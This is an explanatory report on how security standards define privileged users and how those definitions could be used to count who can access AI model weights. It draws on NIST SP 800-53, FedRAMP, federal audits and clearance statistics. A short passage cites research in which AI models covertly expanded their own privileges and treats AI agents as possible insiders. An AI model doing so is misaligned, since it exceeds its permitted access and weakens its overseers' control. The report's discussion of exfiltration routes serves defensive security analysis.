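# Privileged-user definitions in security standards as templates for counting who can access AI model weights

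## Who can reach a model's weights, and why the number is disputed

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. A developer starts with a network of more or less random values and uses very large amounts of text and other data to adjust them until the network does useful work. The result is a large file or set of files that is, for most practical purposes, the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer. Developers say that few people can reach these files, and some proposals would have them report the number, but there is no agreed definition of who should be counted.

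Other fields have faced this problem for longer. Security standards use the term "privileged user" for a person trusted with functions or data that ordinary users cannot reach, but they differ on who qualifies. NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, bases the distinction on administrative functions. PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's standard, bases it on card data and the systems around them, and US nuclear rules base it on jobs and places that would make theft or sabotage possible. Whether any of these definitions would work for AI depends on what counts as access to weights.

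### What a copy gives its holder

A leading model's weights are the product of the computing power, data and technical know-how used to train it. In a study of how to protect weights from theft, the US research organization RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two of the strongest models of the time. It put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that rate, a thief could generate about 15 trillion tokens for the reported cost of training GPT-4. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the layout of its network, but that is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a skilled person might infer it from them.

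Weight access means the ability to read, copy or move a model's weights. A customer who only queries the model doesn't have it. The customer sends text to the developer's servers and receives text back, and the developer can log the exchange, refuse the request or close the account. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, explains that a thief who has the weights can run the model on other machines, where the developer can't monitor it. The thief can also remove the model's trained refusals through fine-tuning, a further round of training, and the developer can't recall the copy. Somebody who queries a model heavily can train a second model to imitate its answers, but doesn't obtain the original weights that way.

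Model weights are files, so it is at least possible to list everyone who has access to them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with the methods and design knowledge behind a model, which sit in source code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Some of that knowledge can pass to an outsider in a short conversation, so a list of everyone with access to it would be close to meaningless. Listing who has access to weights is still complicated, because files can be copied. At the second of RAND's five security levels, a company's internal network may hold several untracked copies because researchers have copied the weights to another server to work on them. The company then has to search for stray copies or block people from making them. Even a careful count for the main storage system would miss everyone who can open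 the copy on the research server.

### One folder, five different counts

Suppose five employees each have a personal account that can open a folder holding one model's weights. Two of them also each have a separate administrator account for maintenance. Software uses two more accounts, one to run training jobs and one to make backups. In total, nine accounts but only five people can open the folder.

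A permission lets one account do one thing, so one account can have several. If the personal accounts and the backup program can only read the folder, while the administrator accounts and the training program can both read and change it, there are twelve permissions. An authorization is a formal decision that a named person may have access. Managers made that decision for four of the five employees. The fifth has access through a project group that somebody once added to the folder, and nobody considered whether that person needed the weights.

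The five employees have nominal access, meaning that a permission list records it. Effective access is what a person could obtain, whether or not a list records it. Six people who are not on the folder's list have effective access. Four are engineers who can edit the training program's code, any of whom could add a line that copies the weights elsewhere. The other two administer the company's login system and could reset a password and sign in as one of the five.

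| What the company counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Permissions | 12 |
| People with effective access | 11 |
| Accounts | 9 |
| People with nominal access | 5 |
| People with an authorization | 4 |

The company could publish "four" or "eleven" without stating anything false, provided it was vague enough about what the number meant.

Effective access is the figure that matters most for theft, but it is also the hardest to produce, because someone has to trace every route to the file and there is no obvious place to stop. A guard with a key to the data centre might count, as might the supplier who maintains the backup software. RAND catalogued 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal weights, including bribery, break-ins and compromised vendors, so a loose enough definition of "could obtain" would include much of the building's staff.

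The figure also depends on company rules unrelated to the folder. If the company required a second person to approve every change to sensitive code, as RAND recommends at its third level, the four engineers could no longer act alone. The number of people with effective access who need no accomplice would fall from eleven to seven, even though the folder's permission list had not changed.

### The experts' disagreement in 2024

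RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts for the 2024 study (its conclusion gives the total as 31). Eight were senior security staff at frontier AI companies, and six were other senior staff there. Six worked on information security in national security agencies, and six were prominent figures in the security industry. The rest were four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organizations and two specialists in insider threats.

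These experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, but they disagreed on how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some held strongly that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others argued that such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND does not report how many experts held each view or whether company staff leaned one way, so the study is good evidence of a dispute but not of where most experts stood.

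Each additional person with access is one more whom an adversary can bribe, threaten or impersonate. But much research software assumes full access. Popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals read the weights directly, so a company that limited this access to twenty people would stop a good deal of work. Some of the disagreement may also have come from different definitions of access. An expert who counted the people able to copy the weights and an expert who counted everyone whose code uses them could have given very different numbers while wanting the same security.

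RAND's own view was that tighter interfaces could do a lot to ease the trade-off between security and productivity. At its third security level, which aims to stop insiders and criminal groups, even authorized users may not read the weights directly. They work through one of three arrangements:

- Reviewed functions. A researcher who wants to fine-tune the model sends inputs and receives the results of the final layer, then sends back corrections, and never sees the weights. The review has to be strict, because a function that returns one harmless-looking weight at a time will return all of them to somebody who calls it often enough.
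- A limit on output. Researchers may run any code they like on a secure server, but only a trickle of data can leave it.
- An isolated room. Researchers work freely on machines with no outside connection, and guards or searches keep storage devices from going in or out.

The number of users still matters under the output limit, because the amount that can leak is the quota multiplied by the number of accounts, and a person with two accounts might well receive two quotas. RAND's illustrative figures include a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for an approved researcher and a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need more than 80 years to carry out a model of 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes), while fifty accounts pooling their quotas would need 20 months. RAND also advises companies to assume that the useful size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file, because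 a compressed or partial copy may still work well. On that assumption, the fifty accounts could finish in two months. They would also far exceed another of the study's example limits, which would keep total output below 1 percent of the weights' size per year.

RAND set separate ceilings on access of 100 people for output-limited work, 50 for the isolated network and 20 for making copies. A company that filled all three allowances would have between 100 and 170 people with some form of access, depending on how much the groups overlapped, but could truthfully say that only 20 people can copy its weights.

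### What later work adds about insiders

The study dates from mid-2024, and its prices and model sizes reflect that time, but insider threats remain a concern in more recent work. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) ranks them among the most significant risks for weight theft and warns that one compromised employee could steal years of research in minutes. It describes states recruiting staff, and applicants using false identities to get remote jobs. Its support for the 2024 findings is not fully independent, since Nevo is a senior author of both works and the newer paper cites the older one on reducing authorized personnel. The newer paper also discloses that several of its authors work for a company that sells security assessments.

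Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and experts, whose ten most important priorities included hardware that protects weights while a model is running and a tamper-resistant module to hold them. Both would limit what an authorized person could take, which is the approach RAND had favoured for easing the dispute over numbers. Neither smaller access lists nor stricter vetting was among the ten.

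Other recent work widens the group that a count might have to cover. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns about contractors with privileged access as well as employees, so a figure for "staff" may leave out people with access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) treats AI models as possible insiders because companies now give them authorized access to systems. It cites research in which models covertly expanded their own privileges. If an AI agent operates the account that runs training jobs in the invented folder, and can choose what to do with it, leaving that account out of the count becomes hard to defend.

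In known cases, insiders have taken valuable material, but mostly not weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, points out that insiders already have valid credentials and so don't need to break in as an outsider would. Its examples include US charges over AI trade secrets allegedly taken from Google and a lawsuit by Yahoo over source code. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that no case of weight theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, whose weights had permanently leaked, citing press reports about Meta and the French developer Mistral. Whether a leak counts as theft also depends partly on the definition used.

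In the most recent case, in October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that, according to the criminal complaint, cameras showed the engineer near the room nearly a dozen times, although he had no authority to enter it, and a camera installed later filmed him inside. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights. Researchers saw the case as a reason for tighter controls on employee access, according to *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026). If the allegations are true, an accurate list of people authorized to use the room would have omitted the person who bugged it.

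### Five questions for any definition

A definition of weight access has to settle five matters before it can produce a number that means the same thing at two companies.

1. What unit does it count? The invented folder gave twelve permissions, nine accounts and five people with nominal access. People are the natural unit for bribery and extortion, but a count of people leaves out software unless the definition brings it in.

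2. What puts someone on the list? It could be a permission, a signed authorization, a job title, or the practical ability to get at the file. Most of the distance between four and eleven comes from this choice.

3. Who draws the boundary? Somebody has to decide which copies of the weights, which surrounding systems and which outside firms fall within the count. A developer that decides this for itself can shrink its number by declaring the research server out of scope, without taking access away from anyone.

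4. How often does someone renew the list? People change teams, and permissions tend to outlive the reason for them. A list that was right in January may be badly wrong by June, and an annual figure could describe a single tidy day.

5. Who checks it, and against what? The checker might be the company's own security team, an assessor whom the company pays, or a government inspector. What they get to see matters as much as who they are. An assessor with nothing but the folder's permission list could confirm all five employees on it and would have no way of finding the other six people who could take the weights.

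## How NIST SP 800-53 defines privilege by administrative function

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US agency that writes security standards for most federal computer systems. Its SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), is a catalogue of controls ranging from login rules to the physical protection of buildings. The controls are mandatory for federal systems, including those that contractors run for agencies. Private companies can use the catalogue voluntarily, so an AI developer has no general duty to apply it to model weights. But NIST intends it partly as a common vocabulary for security, and someone drafting a rule about access to weights could easily borrow its definition of a privileged user.

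### Controls, enhancements and blanks

A control is a safeguard that an organization puts in place, such as a limit on failed login attempts. NIST sorts its controls into 20 families and gives each control a code, so AC-6 is the sixth control in the access control family. Many controls have enhancements that make them more specific or stronger. AC-6(5) is the fifth enhancement of AC-6, and an organization that adopts it has to adopt AC-6 too.

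Many of these controls contain blanks, which NIST calls organization-defined parameters. AC-7, the control on failed logins, requires an organization to limit consecutive failures within some period, and the organization sets both the limit and the period. One company could allow three failures in fifteen minutes and another fifty in an hour, and both could comply.

NIST offers a list of options for some blanks and allows "complete flexibility" for the rest, although a law or policy may dictate the answer. Once the organization fills in a blank, the answer becomes part of the control, and assessors check the system against the completed control. An organization can also use the same control several times with different answers for different systems, so a developer could have a strict version for its main weight store and a looser one for a research cluster.

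Federal agencies also fill in the blanks in NIST's controls. The U.S. Department of Education's *Access Control Standards* (2025) combine the controls with the department's own values. According to their revision history, the department updated AC-2(j), which has a blank for how often an organization reviews its accounts, about seven weeks after the first draft.

### Who counts as privileged

NIST's online glossary treats "superuser" and "privileged user" as synonyms. Its *superuser* entry defines both as a user who is authorized, and therefore trusted, to carry out "security-relevant functions that ordinary users are not authorized to perform". The wording comes from a 2015 glossary for national security systems. The *privileged account* entry defines a privileged account as one "with the authorizations of a privileged user".

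This definition depends mostly on what counts as a security-relevant function. In its notes on AC-6(1), NIST gives four examples: creating accounts, setting permissions, choosing which events the system records, and configuring the tools that detect intruders. It also lists examples of security-relevant information, such as firewall rules, details of how the organization manages its encryption keys, and the lists that determine who can open what. All of these are used to protect a system. None resembles model weights, which are among the things being protected.

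The word "authorized" narrows the definition further. An engineer who could copy the weights by adding a line to a training program has effective access, but isn't authorized to copy them. Because the definition covers only what an organization has allowed, it can't be used to count everyone who could access a file.

The base control, AC-6, sets out least privilege, the principle that people and programs should have only the access they need for their assigned tasks. It applies to all users and has no parameters for the organization to fill in. Under it, a researcher who doesn't need to read the weights for work shouldn't be able to, whether or not that researcher counts as privileged. AC-6's enhancements address privileged users separately, as does an enhancement of AC-2, the control on managing accounts.

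| Enhancement | What the organization must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6(1) | Authorize access to security functions and security-relevant information | Which people or roles, which functions, which information |
| AC-6(2) | Make people with that access use a non-privileged account or role for other work | Which functions or information trigger the rule |
| AC-6(5) | Restrict privileged accounts | The people or roles allowed to have them |
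| AC-6(7) | Review privileges and remove those no longer needed | How often, and whose |
| AC-6(9) | Log the use of privileged functions | No blank |
| AC-6(10) | Prevent non-privileged users from using privileged functions | No blank |
| AC-2(7) | Manage privileged accounts, monitor who has privileged roles, and revoke access that is no longer appropriate | Whether to assign access by role or by personal attributes |

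AC-6(5) comes closest to requiring a list of privileged people, but an organization can fill it in with a role, such as "infrastructure engineers". Counting the people then requires looking up who currently has that role. Counting accounts instead would be misleading, because an administrator who follows AC-6(2) may have one account for changing permissions and another for reading email, so the number of accounts rises as the company becomes more careful.

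The logs required by AC-6(9) could also be used to count the people who used a privileged function in a given month. That number could be much smaller than the number of people able to use one. AC-6(9) and AC-6(10) have no blanks for the organization to fill in, but both depend on what it treats as a privileged function. NIST's examples for AC-6(10) include disabling security controls, creating accounts and managing encryption keys.

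AC-2(7) relies on privileged roles, which NIST describes in its notes as "organization-defined". These roles let their holders perform certain security-relevant functions that ordinary users may not. NIST's examples are all administrators' jobs: key management, account management, database administration, system and network administration, and web administration.

### The researcher and the administrator

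Because NIST SP 800-53 defines privilege by administrative function, its privileged users include an administrator who manages the company's logins, even one who has never opened a model's weights. They need not include a researcher who can copy the weights but administers nothing.

In the invented folder from the previous section, five employees can open the file. Two of them also have administrator accounts, and two other people run the company's login system. Those four administrators are the privileged users. The other three employees aren't privileged, even though they can read the weights, which is enough to copy the whole model. Four people also have a signed authorization for the folder, but at most two of them are privileged users.

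The four engineers who can edit the training program's code are harder to classify. NIST's examples of privileged personnel include "system programmers," but that term more naturally describes people who maintain operating systems. A company could reasonably exclude the engineers and count four privileged users, or include them and count eight.

NIST has good reason to include login administrators and, if the company encrypts the weights, whoever manages the encryption keys. A count limited to people with permission to read the weights would miss them. The definition covers people who can give themselves or others access, but it misses people who already have access and no administrative power. A count of people who could steal the weights needs to include both groups.

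Other federal documents use broader wording. NIST's *privileged access account holder* entry, from guidance on security training, lists "special access to software applications" as an example of a security-relevant function. SP 800-171 is a related standard for organizations that hold sensitive government information. Its text, reproduced on CSF Tools' *03.01.06* page, describes privileged accounts as having elevated access to otherwise restricted resources. Model weights are a restricted resource, so this wording could include the three researchers.

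GSA's *Privileged Identity Playbook* (2022), a guide for federal agencies from the General Services Administration and its partners, repeats the standard definition but adds help-desk staff, managers who approve access requests, and people who can alter data or have access across several data sets. Under the guide, a privileged account can also belong to a machine or an automated process. A manager who approves requests to read the weights would be privileged even if they couldn't open the file. GSA cautions that the guide doesn't provide authoritative definitions. Still, two developers could both say they follow federal guidance on privileged users and get quite different counts.

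### Could a developer fill in the blanks to include weight readers?

A developer could count its researchers as privileged users, because each organization defines its own privileged roles. It could create a privileged role called "weight reader", and it could also name the weights as security-relevant information in AC-6(1). An assessor might object that NIST did not have research files in mind, but the developer could probably defend its choice. NIST's examples appear in discussion notes, which organizations may use as needed, and NIST also says that restricting privileged accounts keeps everyday users away from "privileged information" as well as privileged functions.

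In the invented folder, the declaration would raise the number of privileged users from four to seven without changing anyone's access. The count would still exclude the four engineers unless the company named them as well.

SP 800-53 allows a developer to count people who can read the weights as privileged users, but doesn't require it. A developer that leaves its researchers out of the count could comply just as fully with less work. If a developer treats the weights as security-relevant information, AC-6(2) requires its researchers to use a separate account or role for ordinary tasks. If reading the weights is a privileged function, AC-6(9) requires the developer to log every read, and training and testing programs may read them all day. The broader definition would also give the developer a higher count of privileged users, which would look worse.

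A count based on NIST's definition might also obscure outside testers' access. Another enhancement, AC-6(6), prohibits privileged access by anyone who is not an "organizational user". But NIST lets the organization decide which outsiders have the equivalent status of an employee, and gives contractors and guest researchers as examples. A company could report that no outsiders have privileged access only because it had reclassified those who do as organizational users.

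AC-3(11) fits weights more naturally. It calls for restricting access to data repositories that contain types of information the organization names. A developer could name "model weights" without arguing that reading a file is a security function. The people with access would then appear on the list required by the base control AC-2, under which the organization specifies a system's authorized users, the members of its groups and roles, and what each account may do.

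For a system consisting only of the invented folder, an AC-2 list would contain five people, nine accounts and twelve permissions. This is much closer than the definition of a privileged user to the information needed to count who can access the weights. However, the list shows only nominal access, and the company decides what the system includes. People who can open a stray copy of the weights on another server appear only on that server's list.

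### What FedRAMP fixed and what it left open

An outside body can make these decisions for the organization by filling in the blanks. FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, built its requirements from SP 800-53 and for years set most of the values itself, generally using older standards agreed by the defence and homeland security departments.

FedRAMP's *NIST 800-53 Security Controls Catalog Revision 5* contains the strictest set of requirements, the High baseline. When an employee left or changed jobs, the provider had eight hours to notify the people managing the accounts. It had to disable accounts after 35 days without use, and within one hour of discovering that the account holder was a serious risk. The cloud-software company Cloudaware published copies of two more of the earlier requirements. *AC-6(7) Review of User Privileges (M)(H)*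 gives the rule for reviewing privileges, and *AC-6(5) Privileged Accounts (M)(H)* leaves the list of permitted people or roles blank.

The table compares those values with the rules that FedRAMP adopted in 2026.

| Question | Earlier High baseline | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| How often must the provider review accounts? AC-2(j) | Monthly for privileged access, every six months for other access | Provider decides |
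| Does it assign privileged access by role or by attribute? AC-2(7) | Provider decides | Provider decides |
| Who may have a privileged account? AC-6(5) | Provider decides | Provider decides |
| How often must it review privileges? AC-6(7) | At least once a year | Provider decides |
| Whose privileges must it review? AC-6(7) | "All users with privileges" | Provider decides |

FedRAMP's earlier values set how often providers had to review their privileged accounts but didn't define who was privileged, even though several of the values depended on that word. Because the review was monthly, a provider that called fewer people privileged would have fewer accounts to review each month. The High baseline also allowed three simultaneous sessions for privileged access and two for other access, as FedRAMP noted in an April 2026 proposal.

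Even "all users with privileges" is ambiguous. In AC-2, NIST uses "privileges" to mean any access authorizations an account has. On that reading, the yearly review covered every user, including a researcher who could only read files. But a provider could have taken the phrase to mean privileged users and reviewed only its administrators.

In June 2026 FedRAMP announced that it was removing the vast majority of its values. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) gives two main reasons. Fixed values pushed companies to build special government versions of commercial services, and almost no provider would promise more than the minimum requirement. If FedRAMP asked for something every 30 days, providers wrote "every 30 days" even when they did it daily.

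Microsoft's *Configure identity access controls to meet FedRAMP High Impact level* is consistent with this. It advises customers to review accounts every month for privileged access and every six months for other access, the same intervals FedRAMP had set. But a guide to meeting a requirement would repeat its numbers anyway, so this is weak evidence that the requirement constrained anyone.

FedRAMP expects the change to produce better security and more accurate documents, and it may be right. Each provider must now write down the values it actually follows, for FedRAMP and agencies to review. But the change also makes certified services harder to compare, because they used to share a review schedule and a reader now has to find out what each one chose.

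FedRAMP sets values for three enhancements of AC-6. For AC-6(1), it defines the security functions as "all functions not publicly accessible" and the information as all security-relevant information that is not publicly available. It doesn't specify which people or roles may have access. For AC-6(2), it sets the value to all security functions.

FedRAMP fills in the blank with "all functions not publicly accessible," which doesn't settle whether the researcher who loads a secret model's weights is using a security function. Taken literally, the phrase would include loading the weights, but it would also include opening the staff calendar. Every employee would then be a user of security functions, which makes the definition useless for counting. If the phrase means only security functions that the public can't reach, it again excludes the researcher.

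The value for AC-6(8) may be more useful. This enhancement stops software from running with higher privileges than the person who runs it, who would otherwise gain the extra privileges indirectly. FedRAMP applies it to all software except programs the provider has explicitly documented. The training program can read the weights in the invented folder through its own account. Suppose the four engineers who edit its code also launch it. To let them continue, the company would have to give them permission to read the weights or document the program as an exception. Either step would create a written record of a route to the weights that the folder's permission list doesn't currently show.

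The other blanks most relevant to weights have no externally set values. FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* page lists no assigned values for AC-2 and AC-2(7) under the 2026 rules. It also shows that AC-3(11), the control on repositories, is not in any of FedRAMP's three baselines, so a provider can be certified without naming any type of information to restrict.

FedRAMP's reach is limited because it certifies a particular cloud service, and a developer that sells a model to agencies could keep the cluster where it trains the next model outside that service. The new rules became optional in July 2026 and apply to new certifications from January 1, 2027. Existing services can wait until their first independent assessment completed after that date. FedRAMP will stop accepting new certifications based on this version of the catalogue on June 11, 2027.

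The method would still work for weights if somebody, such as a regulator, completed AC-6(5) or AC-3(11) with a list of the roles and files that every developer must include. NIST allows such ready-made selections of controls, which it calls overlays, and plans some for AI systems.

### What an assessor checks

SP 800-53A is the companion volume for checking whether an organization has carried out the controls. Assessors have three methods, listed in *Assessment Cases Overview*, an archived NIST page. They examine documents and records, interview the people responsible, and test whether mechanisms behave as they should. SP 800-53A breaks each control into statements that the assessor must judge true or false, and suggests the evidence to look at.

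ATO Pathways, a website that reproduces the procedures, lists documents an assessor might examine for the review of privileges under AC-6(7). They include the access policy, a system-generated list of roles and their privileges, records of past reviews and removed privileges, and audit logs. The assessor might then ask the manager who signed the last review how it was done. A simple test would be to try an account whose privileges the company says it has removed.

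AC-2 requires a valid authorization for access, so an assessor who compared the folder's permission list with the signed approvals would find the fifth employee, whose access nobody had authorized. Someone with only the developer's press statement could not make that comparison.

The assessor judges whether the developer did what its completed controls require. For AC-6(5), the first statement on ATO Pathways' *AC-6.5* page is that the people or roles allowed to have privileged accounts "is/are defined". The assessor must also establish that nobody else has such an account. A developer could pass with four privileged users or four hundred, and the assessor has no reason to report the number.

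Assessments can also differ in depth. NIST describes the procedures as flexible and says organizations and assessors can tailor them. In announcing the draft of the current edition, NIST also said assessments are not about checklists or simple pass/fail results. This flexibility makes sense for managing risk, but one assessor might check every account while another checks a sample, and only the first could vouch for a total.

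SP 800-53A therefore verifies a process, and it yields a count only if somebody adds up the names on the system-generated list. To certify that total, an assessor would need a fixed date, a rule for whom to include, and a search for accounts missing from the list. GSA advises agencies to run an automated search of this kind across their databases, applications and cloud services, looking for group accounts, abandoned accounts and default accounts with elevated access. It warns that they may find more than they expect, and it lists an "administrator count" as a possible metric.

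## US government counts of privileged users and clearance holders

US federal agencies have had to report on privileged users of their computer systems and on holders of security clearances. A rule on AI weights would work similarly, with a central office asking many organizations for a count that each must produce from its own records.

### The Cybersecurity Sprint of 2015

On June 12, 2015, federal chief information officer Tony Scott began a government-wide "Cybersecurity Sprint." According to OMB, the White House budget office, agencies had to strengthen their logins, patch critical flaws, and review and reduce their privileged user accounts.

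*Cyber sprint increases use of two factor authentication* (Boyd, 2015) reports that more than 134,000 users could open privileged accounts with low-level authentication. Eighteen major agencies allowed privileged access without a second proof of identity, such as a smart card. The 134,000 figure counts people, but it leaves out privileged users who already had a strong login.

FCW's *After the cyber sprint* (2015) reports that the share of privileged users with strong authentication rose from 33 to 75 percent between April and July. That share depends on who is counted as a privileged user, so an agency can raise it without issuing any new login cards. For example, if 33 of an agency's 100 privileged users log in with a card and the agency takes 56 of the others off the list, 33 of the remaining 44, or 75 percent, have cards.

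Agencies had been told to issue cards and shorten the list at the same time, so the percentage can't show how much each contributed. Much of the gain was probably real, because the share for all users also rose, from 42 to 72 percent, and relabelling privileged users wouldn't affect that. But JD Supra's *White House cyber sprint results are in* points out that the published results left out whether agencies had reduced the number of privileged users.

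### A legal definition without a headcount

Later that year, in section 406 of the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, Congress defined a privileged user as one "who has access to system control, monitoring, or administrative functions". Unlike NIST's definition, it doesn't require the user to be authorized, so it would include an employee who had an administrator's powers by mistake. It still leaves out a researcher who can only read a file.

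The Act gave inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, 240 days to report on systems that handle personal information or national security. They had to describe the controls on privileged users, but Congress didn't ask how many such users there were. The resulting figures are mostly about systems:

- At the Department of Transportation, 11 of 73 sampled systems required privileged users to log in with more than one proof of identity. The figure comes from the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Report Required by Cybersecurity Act of 2015 Section 406* (2016).
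- At the Interior Department, eight of nine tested systems failed to meet minimum standards for access control, according to FedScoop's *Interior falls short in logical access control standards*.

These two results can't be ranked because one is about a particular login requirement and the other is about a whole set of standards. The Transportation auditors also took their definition of a privileged user from NIST, although the law they were reporting under had its own. Transportation officials told them that unclear departmental guidance had led offices to underreport how many systems accepted the government's identity cards.

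The Department of Education Office of Inspector General's *Report on Policies and Practices for Covered Systems* (2016) described the department's rules but mostly didn't check whether staff followed them. The rules required a validated business reason for administrator privileges. Yet in a test for the department's 2014 audit, the inspector general's team had raised the privileges of a basic account on a student-aid system. A year earlier, auditors had found that 824 of 896 inactive accounts were still enabled. A headcount based on the rules would have missed users who could raise their privileges this way, and one based on the account list would have included people who no longer used their access.

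### Separate questions for people and accounts

Agencies' chief information officers also answer yearly questions under FISMA, the main federal law on information security. An earlier version, reproduced in *Privileged Accounts and Users*, required four separate figures:

1. users with privileged network accounts
2. privileged network accounts assigned to users
3. privileged accounts that several people share
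4. individuals assigned to those shared accounts

If six administrators share one login, the third figure is one and the fourth is six. An agency that reported only accounts would report one, even though six people have access.

The questions excluded "non-user accounts", which belong to software, although GSA's guide would include them. An AI agent with its own account wouldn't appear in any of the four figures.

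The questions change from year to year. The first item in *FY25 FISMA CIO Metrics* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, is the number of unclassified systems that each part of an agency operates at each impact level. An AI developer could follow the same order and list every system that holds weights before counting the people with access. If the list omitted a research cluster, a reader could then at least ask why.

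### The NSA's lost spreadsheet

The National Security Agency (NSA) had a strong reason to know how many privileged users it had. Between August 2012 and May 2013, one of its contractors took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents. The NSA responded with 40 security initiatives. One was to reduce the number of privileged users, and the NSA recorded it as complete in July 2013.

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) found that the NSA hadn't known how many privileged users it had before the Secure-the-Net initiative. In June 2013 the NSA gave a number to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, but that number came from a spreadsheet that staff kept by hand and no longer had when the auditors asked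 for it. Despite repeated requests, officials couldn't document how many privileged users there were before and after the NSA reduced the number, or how many people had lost access.

The NSA took privileged access away from some users and made them apply to get it back. Its deputy chief information officer said these users were chosen arbitrarily. The exercise gave the agency a baseline number of privileged users. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General concluded that the NSA should have started reducing the number from that baseline, but the agency had reported the baseline itself as a reduction. The number of privileged users then rose steadily.

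The NSA had the same trouble with its data transfer agents, the people allowed to move files on removable media such as USB drives. Their authorization is probably the closest federal equivalent to permission to copy AI weights. The NSA's list of these agents was corrupted in the months before the breach, so officials estimated the total and acknowledged that they couldn't substantiate it. In early 2014 the NSA required all agents to reapply. It received fewer requests than the estimated number of agents and treated the difference as a reduction. The number of approved agents grew over the next 12 months.

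One person could be both a privileged user and a data transfer agent, so adding the two groups together could count somebody twice. The definitions also changed. The NSA finished sorting its administrators into tiers in December 2014, 17 months after it had recorded the cut as complete. It told the auditors that it had acted quickly because the threat was urgent, which is a fair defence of the security work but doesn't make the counts reliable. The government redacted the figures in the public version, so outsiders can't check them.

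Keeping the spreadsheet would have solved only part of the problem, because the earlier FISMA questions excluded accounts that belonged to no user. Jamison (2026) reports in *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP's IT Access Control* that 76,000 network users at US Customs and Border Protection could get into a single highly privileged service account, meaning an account that software uses. The FISMA questions would not have counted those people's access to it. Auditors also found more than 100 unauthorized paths to administrator rights.

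Regular reviews don't always catch errors in the list either. The FHFA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of FHFA’s Information Security Programs and Practices* examined a cloud system used by the federal housing-finance regulator. Staff had not disabled inactive privileged accounts on time, and the agency's own access review had missed them.

### Eligible for secrets, or able to see them

A security clearance is a decision that a person is eligible for access to classified information, but it doesn't by itself give access to any particular document. The holder also needs a demonstrated "need to know" and must sign a nondisclosure agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023). Eligibility is therefore close to a very broad access authorization, and being "in access" is closer to nominal access.

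ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) lists 4,243,937 people as eligible for access to classified information on October 1, 2019. Of these, 2,949,756 were in access, meaning they had been briefed into classified information. The other 1,294,181, about 30 percent, were not in access. Some of them support the military and might need access at short notice.

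These figures became public only after the Federation of American Scientists, which tracks government secrecy, filed a freedom-of-information request, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Security Clearance* (2021). They were still the latest public figures in October 2023, when the Congressional Research Service updated its guide.

The published totals have changed partly because their definitions have.

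| Year | Published total | Who it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, as first reported | 4.2 million | People in access |
| 2010, as corrected | 4.7 million | Everyone eligible |
| 2011 | 4.86 million | Everyone eligible |
| 2012 | 4.92 million | Everyone eligible |
| 2019 | 4.24 million | Everyone eligible, with 2.95 million of them in access |
| 2022 | 5.4 million | People eligible for classified information or for a sensitive position |

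Security Magazine (2012) describes the correction to the 2010 count, which added about half a million people although no one had received a new clearance. The 2022 figure comes from *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by GAO, Congress's watchdog agency, and covers a wider group. In March 2023 a senior defence official still told the Senate that about 4.2 million Americans had clearances. The 2022 figure is more than a quarter higher, and at least part of the difference comes from the wording.

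A fall in the count can also be misleading. The number of people eligible but not in access dropped by 203,449 in fiscal year 2015, and ODNI linked the year's reductions to a cleanup of Defense Department data, according to Executive Gov. Some of the drop may therefore reflect the removal of outdated records rather than people losing eligibility.

The clearance totals also leave out some people who can see classified information. The president, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices don't need clearances, and agencies can grant temporary access before a background investigation is finished. An AI developer that counted signed authorizations could likewise leave out a chief executive whose access came with the job. In the invented folder, a clearance-style table would have room for someone with an authorization but no access, but no obvious place for the fifth employee, who has access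 without an authorization.

### What a common database fixed

According to the Federation of American Scientists, ODNI official John Fitzpatrick told a House subcommittee in December 2010 that the government could determine whether any individual had a clearance, but not precisely how many people had one. He explained that the databases weren't built to count them. A developer with a separate permission list on each server could likewise be able to look up any one researcher's access without knowing how many people have access in total.

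Congress had by then required an annual report. The statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires counts of employees and contractors at each clearance level as of October 1. ODNI combined records from its own database, the Defense Department's and the government personnel office's, then removed duplicates. The 2011 total was still "likely to include some duplicate entries", though only a minimal number, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2012). ODNI said it had ensured that the 2019 total had none.

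The clearance figures are more useful than the NSA's because they are dated, count individual people, and draw on records matched across organizations. If two AI developers used the same contractor, each would count that person, and nobody could reliably add their totals without a shared record like the one US nuclear plants keep.

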